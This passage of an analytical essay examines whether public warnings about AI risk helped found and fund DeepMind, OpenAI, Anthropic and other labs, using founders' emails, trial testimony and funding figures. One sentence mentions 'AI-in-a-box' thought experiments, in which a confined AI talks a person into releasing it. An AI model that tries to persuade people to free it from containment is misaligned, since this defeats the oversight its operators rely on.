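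A better argument for giving the warnings some credit is that they helped sustain the small network through which DeepMind found funding. Yudkowsky could introduce people to Thiel because Thiel knew and funded his institute, which by 2010 existed largely to prevent an AI catastrophe. But the network also included enthusiasts such as Kurzweil and Goertzel, and Thiel might well have attended an AGI conference whose organisers were not motivated by fear.

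### Musk and Tallinn

Fear played a part in Musk's investment. He met Hassabis because Thiel had funded both of them. According to Mallaby's talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Musk said he was working on the most important project in the world, because people could go to Mars if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that his AI could build its own rocket and follow them. After a long silence, Musk said he wanted to do AI too.

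Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk dates the meeting to 2012 and reports that Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor what it was doing. Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not to make a return. Mallaby puts more weight on ambition and describes Musk as wanting to be the dominant industrialist of the century. Musk could have been both frightened and ambitious, and either motive would have led him to buy a stake.

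This conversation is an example of the awareness mechanism. Hassabis told Musk that AGI would be powerful enough to chase humanity to another planet, and Musk responded by investing in DeepMind. But the warning was private, and it came from a founder whose company needed investors. Hassabis could have made the same remark even if every author and campaigner had kept quiet about AI risk. The episode shows that someone can find AGI frightening and still invest in it, but not how many readers of a public warning would do the same.

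Of DeepMind's early investors, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, best fits the theory that public warnings bring in money. In May 2011, about six months after DeepMind's launch, he discussed Yudkowsky's institute by phone with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to the edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn said the institute was the first group to bring the problem of Friendly AI to his attention. He put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits and compared the situation to having a terminal disease. He also said the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, commercial or not. These views gave him a reason to back a lab whose founders talked about safety.

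Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was on the same call. Tallinn compared work on AI safety to defusing a bomb. Amodei objected that they might not understand the bomb at all, and that the actions they thought would defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off.

Tallinn's stake was small, though, and accounts often exaggerate his role. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* describes him as an early financial supporter and board member, and Fortune (2020) calls him an early investor. In a comment thread headed *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn wrote that he took no part in the first round, and that his investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. A public warning probably led Tallinn to invest in an AGI lab, but the lab already existed and had its first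 backer.

His money and Musk's may have mattered more than their size suggests, because Founders Fund was losing enthusiasm. As the sums grew, Nosek's partners asked what the product would be, and Hassabis thought the question showed they didn't understand AGI. According to Mallaby's interview with Ferriss, Founders Fund promised to lead the third round and pulled out at the last minute, though it still contributed. The LessWrong review reports that by late 2012 Thiel considered DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream. DeepMind still had some investors who weren't frightened of AI, including Horizons Ventures, the investment firm of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, which backed it before its sale.

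### Google's purchase

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about £400 million, or roughly $650 million. DeepMind had published its Atari result the month before. The prominent warnings of 2014, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, came after the purchase.

The Atari paper probably didn't start the negotiations either, since a deal of that size takes more than a few weeks. But DeepMind could have shown its results to potential buyers before publishing them. Google also had its own reasons to be interested. Mallaby traces Google co-founder Larry Page's interest partly to his father, an academic who had worked on early AI. Tallinn said in the 2011 call that Google "actually is working on AGI", and the transcript names the company's lead AGI developer.

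Musk may have helped bring about the sale by accident. The LessWrong review reports that he boasted to Page about his stake in DeepMind, which possibly prompted Google to pursue it. If so, the remark about Mars contributed indirectly to the sale, because it had led Musk to invest. Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg seemed just as excited about augmented reality and 3D printing as about AI. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, but Hassabis told him that he lacked the necessary computing power. With Google and Facebook both bidding, DeepMind would very probably have found a rich owner even if Musk had never mentioned it to Page.

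Google's money mattered far more than anything the early investors provided. Mallaby estimates that Google spent close to $10 billion on DeepMind's research and development over the following decade, more than 4,000 times what Founders Fund initially invested.

### Would DeepMind have found the money anyway?

Altman is right that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funded and that hardly anyone took AGI seriously at the time. How much that help mattered depends on whether anyone else would have invested. Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), a post on an angel investor's blog, quotes Hassabis recalling that finding initial funding "was very hard". The blogger adds that he would have passed too, since DeepMind had no product, no revenue and no obvious way of getting any. Mallaby goes further, saying there was "no plan B" and nobody else crazy enough to invest. That may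 be a biographer's exaggeration, since nobody can know what a few more months of pitching would have produced, but money for AGI was clearly scarce.

This scarcity makes any single introduction more valuable, which supports Altman's case. It also counts against the idea that warnings attract investors. By 2010, Yudkowsky had been warning about AI for years, and his institute's conferences had drawn hundreds of people interested in the subject. If his warnings readily turned listeners into investors, Hassabis should have had several investors to choose from.

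Yudkowsky's introduction may have made little difference on its own. Hassabis and Legg were already at the Summit and could have approached Thiel themselves, and Hassabis had prepared a line about chess. Without the institute and its Summit, they might have had to search longer and find a different investor.

Even without Yudkowsky's network, a team led by Hassabis would probably have found a backer by 2013, perhaps inside Google or Facebook. In autumn 2012 a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google bought Hinton's start-up the following March. By the end of 2013 Facebook was setting up an AI lab. A reasonable upper guess is therefore that Yudkowsky's network brought DeepMind forward by two or three years. The effect on the arrival of AGI itself was probably smaller, because Google was already working on it. The main reason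 to guess higher is that DeepMind's sale contributed to Musk's quarrel with Google, which helped lead to the creation of a rival, OpenAI.

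## The 2014–2015 warnings and the founding of OpenAI

OpenAI is the most important test of the narrow claim that warnings moved a handful of founders and funders. Two of its founders, Musk and Altman, publicly praised *Superintelligence*, and they started an AGI lab within a year and a half of the book's publication. The evidence is unusually good because Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, in 2024, and the case made many of the founders' private emails public.

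### Altman before and after the book

Altman was interested in AGI before Bostrom's book came out. In his blog post *AI*, from about February 2014, he described telling a friend that AI was the technology trend the friend was probably ignoring. Altman thought that AGI might work and that, if it did, it would be "the biggest development in technology ever". His reasons for optimism were technical. He cited the researcher Andrew Ng's view that all learning may come from a single algorithm, and he wrote that several companies, some of them "recently acquired", were making impressive progress in secret. (Google had just bought DeepMind.) He didn't mention extinction, and came closest to expressing worry when he wondered whether people should want conscious machines at all.

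That same month he became president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, as its co-founder Graham (2014) announced in *Sam Altman for President*. He now had the money and contacts to act on his interest.

By early 2015 Altman sounded frightened. In a two-part post, *Machine intelligence* (2015), he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the topic. The post also shows signs of Yudkowsky's influence. Altman mentioned the "AI-in-a-box" thought experiments that Yudkowsky made famous, in which a confined AI tries to talk a person into releasing it. He also thanked Luke Muehlhauser, then head of Yudkowsky's institute, for reading drafts. This gives some support to Altman's later remark that Yudkowsky was critical to OpenAI, although in 2015 he praised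 Bostrom rather than Yudkowsky.

Even after the warnings, Altman thought AGI was "probably still decades away", but the technology had surprised him. Neural networks had begun to caption photos of complex scenes, and a program, probably DeepMind's Atari player, had learned to beat people at video games. He wrote that he was always surprised how unimpressed most people seemed. Both warnings and capability releases influenced him in the same twelve months, and he probably couldn't have said how much each contributed.

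He proposed regulation in which governments would monitor the groups working on superhuman AI, require safeguards such as computers with no outside connection, and fund groups that complied. Ideally, he wrote, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". The second aim also gives people who consider themselves the good guys a reason to start a lab.

### Musk and the Puerto Rico conference

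Musk wrote on Twitter on 3 August 2014 that *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The book's American edition was not due until 1 September, according to East Idaho News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014). Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, also quotes another post, in which Musk hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". By October he was saying that governments needed to begin regulating AI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*.

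But he had invested in DeepMind about two years earlier, after Hassabis alarmed him in private, so the book can't have introduced him to the subject. Bostrom may have given him better arguments for a fear he already had.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a closed conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI. Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and DeepMind's three founders attended, as did Ilya Sutskever, then a leading researcher at Google and later OpenAI's chief scientist. The meeting led to the institute's open letter that month, and within days Musk pledged $10 million for AI safety research.

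Anyone judging the warnings in spring 2015 would therefore have seen one large donation to safety research, two calls for regulation from prominent businessmen, and no new lab. The plan for a lab appears in Altman's emails that May.

### From a regulation letter to a lab

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, according to the court document reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and thought it could attract many of the top 50 or so people in the field. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

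Sam Altman's May 2015 email to Elon Musk is probably the most direct written evidence of the awareness mechanism. Altman, who had recently called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, considered whether its development could be stopped, concluded that it almost certainly could not, and proposed starting a project to build it. But his proposal also relied on two premises that the warnings did not supply: that nobody could stop AI, and that someone other than Google should build it first. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues that a race between rival projects would make a catastrophe more likely.

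A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan, which Field describes in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. A team of seven to ten people would try to "create the first general AI", with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use it for the good of the world. Musk answered, "Agree on all."

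The same email mentions a "regulation letter", which Altman wanted to hold back until the lab was under way. He was happy to leave Musk off as a signatory, and wanted to present the letter as coming from someone who was now building AI and had been thinking about what limits the world needed. For a while the two men had been planning both the lab and a public call for restraint, but no such letter accompanied OpenAI's launch, and they never finished one.

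Brockman joined that summer. *My path to OpenAI*, which he wrote years before the lawsuit, traces his interest in AI to reading Turing after high school and trying to program a chatbot. He left the payments company Stripe in 2015 and taught himself deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. When Altman called him in June, he already planned to start an AI company within a year. Altman told him that the lab's purpose was "to build safe human-level AI", and Brockman knew at once that he had found his partner.

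About a month later Altman hosted a dinner in Menlo Park for Brockman, Musk, Sutskever, Dario Amodei and a few others. They discussed how far away human-level AI was and what kind of organization could make it beneficial. They settled on a nonprofit doing cutting-edge research, and concluded that it was still "not obviously impossible" to assemble a top research team from scratch.

By autumn the emails were about money and control. Altman proposed a "Safety Board" that would hold a "second key" to the release of anything dangerous. In November Musk wrote that if he really believed AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat", then "action should follow belief", even if that left less time for SpaceX and Tesla. This is the clearest evidence in his known writing from before the launch that fear of AI moved him to act. In the same exchange he suggested calling the lab "Freemind",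 to contrast it with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", which shows that he also feared Hassabis and Google owning AI.

OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015. Three weeks earlier, Brockman had sent Musk a draft announcement from YC Research, titled *Introducing YC AI*. The draft opens with the recent successes of neural networks at recognising objects and speech, and mentions existential risk once, in brackets, alongside job displacement. The founders were writing for researchers they wanted to hire, many of whom thought such fears were silly, so the draft probably understates how worried the founders were.

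### A billion dollars pledged and far less received

Brockman's draft said that donors had committed more than $100 million. Musk replied that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He told them to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever the other donors did not. The figure in the launch announcement was therefore partly meant to attract recruits, though Musk insisted the commitment was real.

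Musk gave about $38 million in quarterly donations and office rent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman gave $3.75 million at the start. OpenAI has said that its nonprofit received roughly $130 million in total donations, including a grant from Open Philanthropy. That is about 13% of the announced $1 billion, and Musk gave a little under a third of it. In August 2017, while the founders were quarrelling over who would control a planned for-profit company, Musk's money manager withheld the usual $5 million quarterly payment, and Musk told him to keep doing so.

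For a start-up lab, though, $38 million was a lot. OpenAI spent only about $11 million in 2016, its first full year, most of it on staff. A few rich people could have paid that without Musk, and Peter Thiel and LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman were already on the donor list. Musk's promise to make up the difference was harder to replace, because it let a lab with no results tell researchers that it could survive against Google.

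### What the founders said under oath

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk told the jury that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). A speciesist, as the word is usually spelled, is someone who unfairly favours their own species. *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (Dawn, 2026) gives a fuller version, in which Musk asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page said that would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk wanted "the opposite of Google", which he took to be an open-source nonprofit.

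The quarrel with Page may well have happened roughly as Musk described it, but it was probably not the only cause of OpenAI. Isaacson's biography dates it to 2013, which would mean Musk went two years without starting a lab. The New York Times placed it at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, after he had already written "Agree on all". The timing would fit a single cause well only if the quarrel took place in early 2015.

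Musk also testified that he "came up with the idea" and the name for OpenAI and provided all the initial funding. But Altman's email of 25 May reads like a new proposal, and Altman also put in money. The two men may have discussed a lab earlier, since they had been talking about AI for some time.

Altman told the court that the founders started OpenAI partly because they believed no one person should be in charge of AGI. He also said he almost didn't start it because Google seemed so far ahead (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He called Musk a "critical contributor" but said Musk had demanded total control of the for-profit company. Local News Matters reported that Brockman disputed Musk's story of how Sutskever came to join.

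All three had a great deal riding on their versions:

- **Musk** was seeking more than $150 billion in damages on the theory that OpenAI had betrayed a charitable mission. A founding story about saving humanity from Google made the mission look sacred and made him look like its author. He also owned a competitor, xAI. He testified that only keeping AI away from people trying to make money on it could stop it from "killing us all", and then acknowledged that xAI is for-profit, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports.
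- **Altman** stood to lose his job, because Musk had asked the court to remove him. He was better off if the jury saw Musk as one important donor among several founders, who left when he couldn't have control.
- **Brockman** faced removal too, and held a stake worth nearly $30 billion without having invested any money of his own, according to Newsday (2026).

None of them had any reason to say that OpenAI began as an ordinary bid for money or fame, so their agreement that worries about AGI led to its founding is weaker evidence than it looks. The jury didn't settle the matter either, because it never ruled on the merits. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that on 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge dismissed the case and Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

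The 2015 emails are better evidence because they predate the litigation, but they are biased too. Altman was asking for money from Musk, who distrusted Google and had spent a year publicly warning that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman would have written about safety and Google regardless of what he privately thought. Even his co-founders Brockman and Sutskever were unsure of his motives, and in September 2017 they asked him in an email, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

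### The case that OpenAI needed the warnings

This case depends mainly on Musk. He gave OpenAI more money in its early years than any other individual is known to have given, backed the billion-dollar pledge, and helped recruit. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a massive counteroffer. Musk offered to phone anyone who was wavering and asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes". Sutskever committed about an hour before the announcement was due. OpenAI would have been a much less serious lab without Sutskever, who might have stayed at Google if Musk had not been involved.

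Musk said at the time that he did all this because he thought AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence. Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference almost certainly influenced that belief. Sutskever's choice is also hard to explain by pay, since he testified that he turned down $6 million a year at Google.

Altman's change of tone also suggests that the warnings contributed to OpenAI's founding. In early 2014 he found AGI exciting, but we know of nothing he did about it. He then read the warnings, wrote about them, and within months was recruiting for a lab.

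The argument is weakened by uncertainty about how much of Musk's fear came from public warnings. By his own account, private conversations with Hassabis and Page came first or mattered more, and he might have reached the same view of AI without Bostrom. At most, the warnings strengthened his fear and made it easier to discuss with serious people.

### The case that it did not

Most of what OpenAI needed was available without public warnings about AI risk. Altman already thought AGI would be the biggest technology ever, and by the time Brockman left Stripe, Altman had been thinking about "spinning up an AI lab" at Y Combinator. Brockman was going to start an AI company anyway. Deep learning had begun to work so well that sceptics were changing their minds, and Brockman won over a doubting friend by showing him Google's translation app on his phone.

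Researchers also had ordinary reasons to want an independent lab. Google and Facebook had hired much of the field, and a nonprofit offered freedom to publish and a chance to start something new with talented colleagues. The pay was also decent, though some could have earned more elsewhere. Brockman's emails from early 2016 show that OpenAI offered founding staff $275,000 a year plus stock in Y Combinator.

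The rivalry with Google takes up more of the emails than extinction does. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Someone can fear that DeepMind will win without believing that AI might escape human control, and two very ambitious men might have found a reason to compete with Google anyway.

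The rivalry was partly a product of the warnings, as defenders of the first view can argue, since it hardly matters who builds AGI unless AGI is enormously powerful. But Altman already believed in early 2014 that AGI would be enormously powerful, before he had shown any sign of being afraid of it. The warnings seem to have added urgency and a moral justification.

### Whether, when and with what aims

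The question of whether the warnings "caused" OpenAI has three parts, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

The warnings fully caused OpenAI only if nobody would ever have started a similar lab without them, which is very unlikely. Brockman, Altman and many others in Silicon Valley were looking for a way into AI, so somebody would have started another well-funded lab aiming at AGI, though it might not have employed Sutskever or been associated with Musk.

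The warnings probably led OpenAI to start earlier, but the emails can't show how much earlier. Brockman's plans suggest that without the warnings it would have started about a year later. Altman testified that he nearly gave up because of Google's lead, and he might have done so without Musk's promise, which suggests a longer delay. A delay of a few months to three years seems reasonable, with the lower half of that range more likely.

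The evidence that the warnings had an effect is strongest for OpenAI's aims. The founders made it a nonprofit, included safety in its mission, and planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity. If Brockman had started an AI company without Musk or the warnings, it would probably have been an ordinary start-up. Critics of the plan also influenced it. In January 2016, someone forwarded Musk's circle the argument that giving away powerful AI could make the world more dangerous, and Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer.

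OpenAI did not keep all of these aims. In December 2016 Musk wrote that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because it reduced the sense of urgency. The following year the founders negotiated over a for-profit company because they had concluded that donations could not pay for the computing power they needed.

### From the founding to the pace of AGI

Even if the warnings had been wholly responsible for OpenAI's founding, they would not necessarily have been as responsible for progress toward AGI. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, in June 2017. OpenAI released its first GPT model a year later, after spending much of its early effort on systems that played video games and controlled robots.

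If the warnings brought OpenAI's founding forward by two years, which is a generous estimate, the lab would otherwise have opened in December 2017, half a year after the transformer appeared. It could then have started on language models not much later than it did. It would have had two years' less experience and perhaps lacked some of its best people, so ChatGPT might still have come later, but plausibly by less than two years.

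OpenAI then turned to scaling, training ever larger models on ever more text, which cost far more than the early donors had given. Microsoft, which could see the company's research, invested $1 billion in 2019, about 26 times Musk's total contribution. Musk had left the board the year before, after writing that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He also did not see the promise of the work that led to ChatGPT. Brockman testified that Musk called one of its predecessors "stupid", according to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk's Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026). The donor whom the warnings supposedly moved had therefore left, unimpressed by the research, before the decisive investments.

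There is a serious argument that the warnings mattered a great deal. Google had the transformer, the money and the computers, and by 2021 it had a capable chatbot that it had not released to the public. OpenAI scaled up faster and released its product publicly, which pushed Google to hurry. If no other lab would have done that for years, then even a small contribution to OpenAI's founding in 2015 had a large effect in 2022. But that effect would have depended on many later decisions that people made for their own reasons, and nobody reading *Superintelligence* in 2014 could have predicted that the book would contribute to the release of a chatbot.

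## Investment in AI labs by people who fear AI

Funding of AI labs by people who fear AI is the easiest form of the awareness mechanism to trace, because there are records of the amounts, the dates and often the stated reasons. Three of the people involved, Tallinn, Karnofsky and Amodei, were on the May 2011 phone call about AI risk. Ten years later, Karnofsky's foundation had given OpenAI $30 million, Amodei had left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Tallinn had led Anthropic's first funding round.

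### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. It received no equity, but Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the foundation wrote that it wanted to be closely involved with one of the few companies or nonprofits advancing the state of the art, partly because it thought such organizations could make safety research respectable. It expected that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would have "far more influence over how things play out" than groups that only work on reducing risk.

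The foundation clearly made the grant out of concern about risk, though it also expected AI progress to be good for society overall. It did not credit any particular warning for its decision. The grant came two years and eight months after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published.

OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy, a funder worried about AI, for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed funding the whole lab, most of whose work was on making AI more capable.

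Personal ties may have influenced the funding as much as fear of AI did. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, advised the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. However, these friends also moved in circles where people worried about AI.

### Anthropic's first two rounds

The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in early 2021, partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety. On 28 May Anthropic (2021) announced a first funding round of $124 million, led by Tallinn. The other investors included Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, a nonprofit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants.

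According to Semafor, Tallinn doubted that AI was dangerous until he talked to Yudkowsky for four hours in March 2009. He invested in Anthropic twelve years later. He described his strategy as wanting to "displace money that doesn't care". He thought it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but "on the other hand, this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed everyone up.

Accounts differ on whether Tallinn or Amodei contacted the other first. According to Semafor, Tallinn got in touch as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI. According to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), Amodei was looking for investors and approached Tallinn among others. Semafor's account fits the awareness mechanism better, since it would mean that an investor sought out a lab because he feared AI.

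The second round, in April 2022, raised $580 million. Anthropic said that Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round and that Tallinn invested again. Bankman-Fried belonged to the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with its money, and his foundation listed AI risk among its priorities. But the announcement doesn't give his reasons for investing, so his motive is less certain than Tallinn's. Neither round's announcement mentions extinction. In the first, Dario Amodei said Anthropic's research would let it build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems".

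### xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Aschenbrenner's fund

Musk incorporated his company xAI on 9 March 2023, before the pause letter came out, so the letter can't have caused him to start it. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher Émile Torres points out that Musk announced xAI on 12 July, four months after signing the letter, but he was already preparing to compete when he called for a pause.

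Older warnings could have influenced Musk, since he had feared AI for about a decade. In April 2023 he argued on television that an AI built to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. Axios reported that at the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer suggested Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge. His behaviour is consistent with both that description and sincere fear.

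Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. In June, 13 months after signing the extinction statement, he launched Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The founders called building safe superintelligence "the most important technical problem of our time" and planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. In September they raised $1 billion, mostly from ordinary venture capital firms. At least one major investor, Andreessen Horowitz, had a co-founder who openly rejected the founders' fear of AI. Marc Andreessen had called the AI-risk movement a cult the year before.

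Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, which forecast AGI by about 2027 and treated it as a national security issue. He announced an investment firm at the same time, so the essay didn't give him the idea, but it was probably very effective advertising for the firm. His first backers were the investors Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman, and Patrick and John Collison, the founders of Stripe. By mid-2025 the firm managed more than $1.5 billion.

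Aschenbrenner's stated reason was largely that people who saw AGI coming could make a great deal of money before everyone else noticed. His investors were therefore investing because of the essay's forecast, and the danger had little to do with their decision. The firm put most of its money into listed companies that make chips or supply power. Those companies receive nothing when it buys their shares from other shareholders, so $1.5 billion under management amounts to far less than $1.5 billion of extra AI development.

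### From most of the money to almost none

There are two ways to estimate how much of Anthropic's early funding came from people who feared AI. The narrow estimate includes only the amounts attributed to Tallinn, who put $25 million into the first round according to Salon, and FTX, which put $500 million into the second. The broad estimate includes all the money in both rounds, which is too generous because Schmidt and others may have invested for ordinary reasons.

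| Money counted | Total raised | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, May 2021 | $124 million | 20% | 100% |
| Both rounds, April 2022 | $704 million | 75% | 100% |
| Adding Google's investment, early 2023 | $1.0 billion | 52% | 70% |
| Everything before the stock market listing, October 2026 | $141 billion | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Everything after it, November 2026 | about $260 billion | 0.2% | 0.3% |

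The $141 billion figure comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing. The last row adds the public offering of about $93.5 billion, minus roughly $2 billion for shares the founders sold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*). It also adds a private sale of $26 billion in shares to companies including Google and Nvidia (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Some later investors may also fear AI, and Aschenbrenner's fund has bought a stake, but another billion dollars from such people would raise their share by only about 0.4 percentage points.

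The share of OpenAI's funding that came from people who fear AI also collapsed. Musk's $38 million and Open Philanthropy's $30 million made up about 52% of the roughly $130 million that OpenAI's nonprofit received. By 2024 Microsoft had invested $13 billion, which reduced the two donors' combined share to about 0.5%, and OpenAI has raised far more since.

The calculation is less useful for the other two labs. At Safe Superintelligence, the share was small from the start, unless one counts the investment fund that Gross ran with Friedman. At xAI, the share depends on how much of the money was Musk's own, which is hard to separate from what he raised from others. He had raised $6 billion by mid-2024, and SpaceX, which he controls, later bought xAI.

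People who blame the warnings emphasise the early investment, because later investors can only fund a lab that already exists. By the time Google invested, Anthropic had a team, research results and a chatbot. Torres concludes that without people who feared AI there would probably be no AGI race.

Later funding matters more for what the labs can build, because the early investors could never have afforded the computing power needed to train a frontier model. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026, about 92 times as much as in its first two rounds combined. The announcement cited customer and revenue figures (Anthropic, 2026), and the firms that led the round, such as Sequoia Capital, are ordinary technology investors.

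However, the early investors' share of all money raised understates their importance. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic still had $131 billion of its $141 billion on hand in October 2026, and this unspent money had not yet paid for any training. If Anthropic's net spending is about $10 billion, the first two rounds equal about 7% of it, and they paid for nearly everything in the company's first two years.

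But these shares of Anthropic's funding don't measure the effect of the money, which depends on whether others would have invested instead. If they would have, even 75% of the early funding could have changed nothing. Otherwise, Anthropic might not exist without this money, even if it was only 0.3% of the total.

### Would ordinary investors have paid?

Tallinn has written that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a better price for the founders. He says the founders avoided venture capital because they did not want its profit motive to shape their early strategy. He has an obvious interest in believing that Anthropic would have been funded without him, but he also knows the market.

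Funding for comparable companies supports his claim about the first round. The language-model company Cohere raised $125 million from ordinary investors in February 2022, and Inflection, which Mustafa Suleyman co-founded after leaving Google, raised $225 million that spring. Amodei had led much of the work on GPT-3, so he could surely have raised $124 million from ordinary investors too.

The second round would have been harder to replace. It came in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, and its $580 million was more than twice what Inflection got. Without Bankman-Fried, Anthropic would probably have raised less, bought less computing power and sought more money in 2023, when it was plentiful. That might have delayed Anthropic by six months to a year. It would have delayed AGI by less, because OpenAI and Google would have continued their work. Perhaps it would not have delayed AGI at all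 if these rivals had attracted Anthropic's researchers, even if they had also felt less pressure to hurry.

The 2017 grant can't have caused OpenAI's founding, which came more than a year earlier. After reviewing correspondence from 2016 and discussing it with Karnofsky, one defender of the grant thinks that without it OpenAI would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit company sooner. On this view, the grant may even have slowed OpenAI down. Critics answer that research is unpredictable, and that a lab with less money can afford fewer expensive experiments before it has to impress an investor.

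The size of the grant gives the critics some support. At $10 million a year, it was almost as much as OpenAI spent in all of 2016. It would also have covered half of the yearly funding OpenAI stood to lose when Musk stopped his quarterly payments in August 2017. But Musk's co-founders had other rich friends, and Microsoft invested just two years later, so an acceleration of a few months seems more plausible than one of years.

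### Displacing careless money

If ordinary investors would have funded Anthropic anyway, then Tallinn's money displaced theirs, as he intended. But the displaced investors can still invest that money elsewhere. Suppose his $25 million kept out $25 million from a venture firm, which then put $10 million of it into another AI company. AI companies as a whole would have $10 million more than if Tallinn had not invested. The strategy avoids adding money to AI only if the displaced investors spend all of that money outside AI.

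Money from investors who fear AI may still have improved how Anthropic behaved. The company told its first investors that it expected to concentrate on research at first, and Tallinn says it could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited because of safety concerns. Investors who wanted quick returns might have objected. But Safe Superintelligence took money from ordinary venture capitalists and released no product in its first year, so the founders' wishes may matter more than the investors'.

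Any patience the early funding allowed did not last. Before the listing, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and both also sell competing models. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as describing a plan to have AI improve itself, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also notes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly.

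Tallinn also defends investing on the grounds that he spends the proceeds on AI safety. Grants through one of his main channels rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. He says much of his wealth was hard to turn into cash, which Anthropic's listing should make easier. Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged 80% of their shares to charity, though Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the pledges are not legally binding. The founders' combined holdings are worth about $142 billion, so even 1% of the pledged amount would exceed $1 billion. Such plans can fail, as happened with the Anthropic shares held by FTX. The exchange collapsed in November 2022, and the administrators sold the shares for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors.

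### Buying influence

Open Philanthropy said openly that it was paying for influence. The blogger Hoffman objected to the price in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. A commenter suggested that the foundation simply wanted to spend $30 million on AI and nobody else could absorb that much, but Hoffman replied that this contradicted the foundation's explanation.

It is hard to say what the seat achieved. According to one second-hand account, it led to good changes that confidentiality agreements keep secret. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman as chief executive, but they could not sustain the decision against opposition from OpenAI's staff and Microsoft. Altman returned within a week, and Toner left the board.

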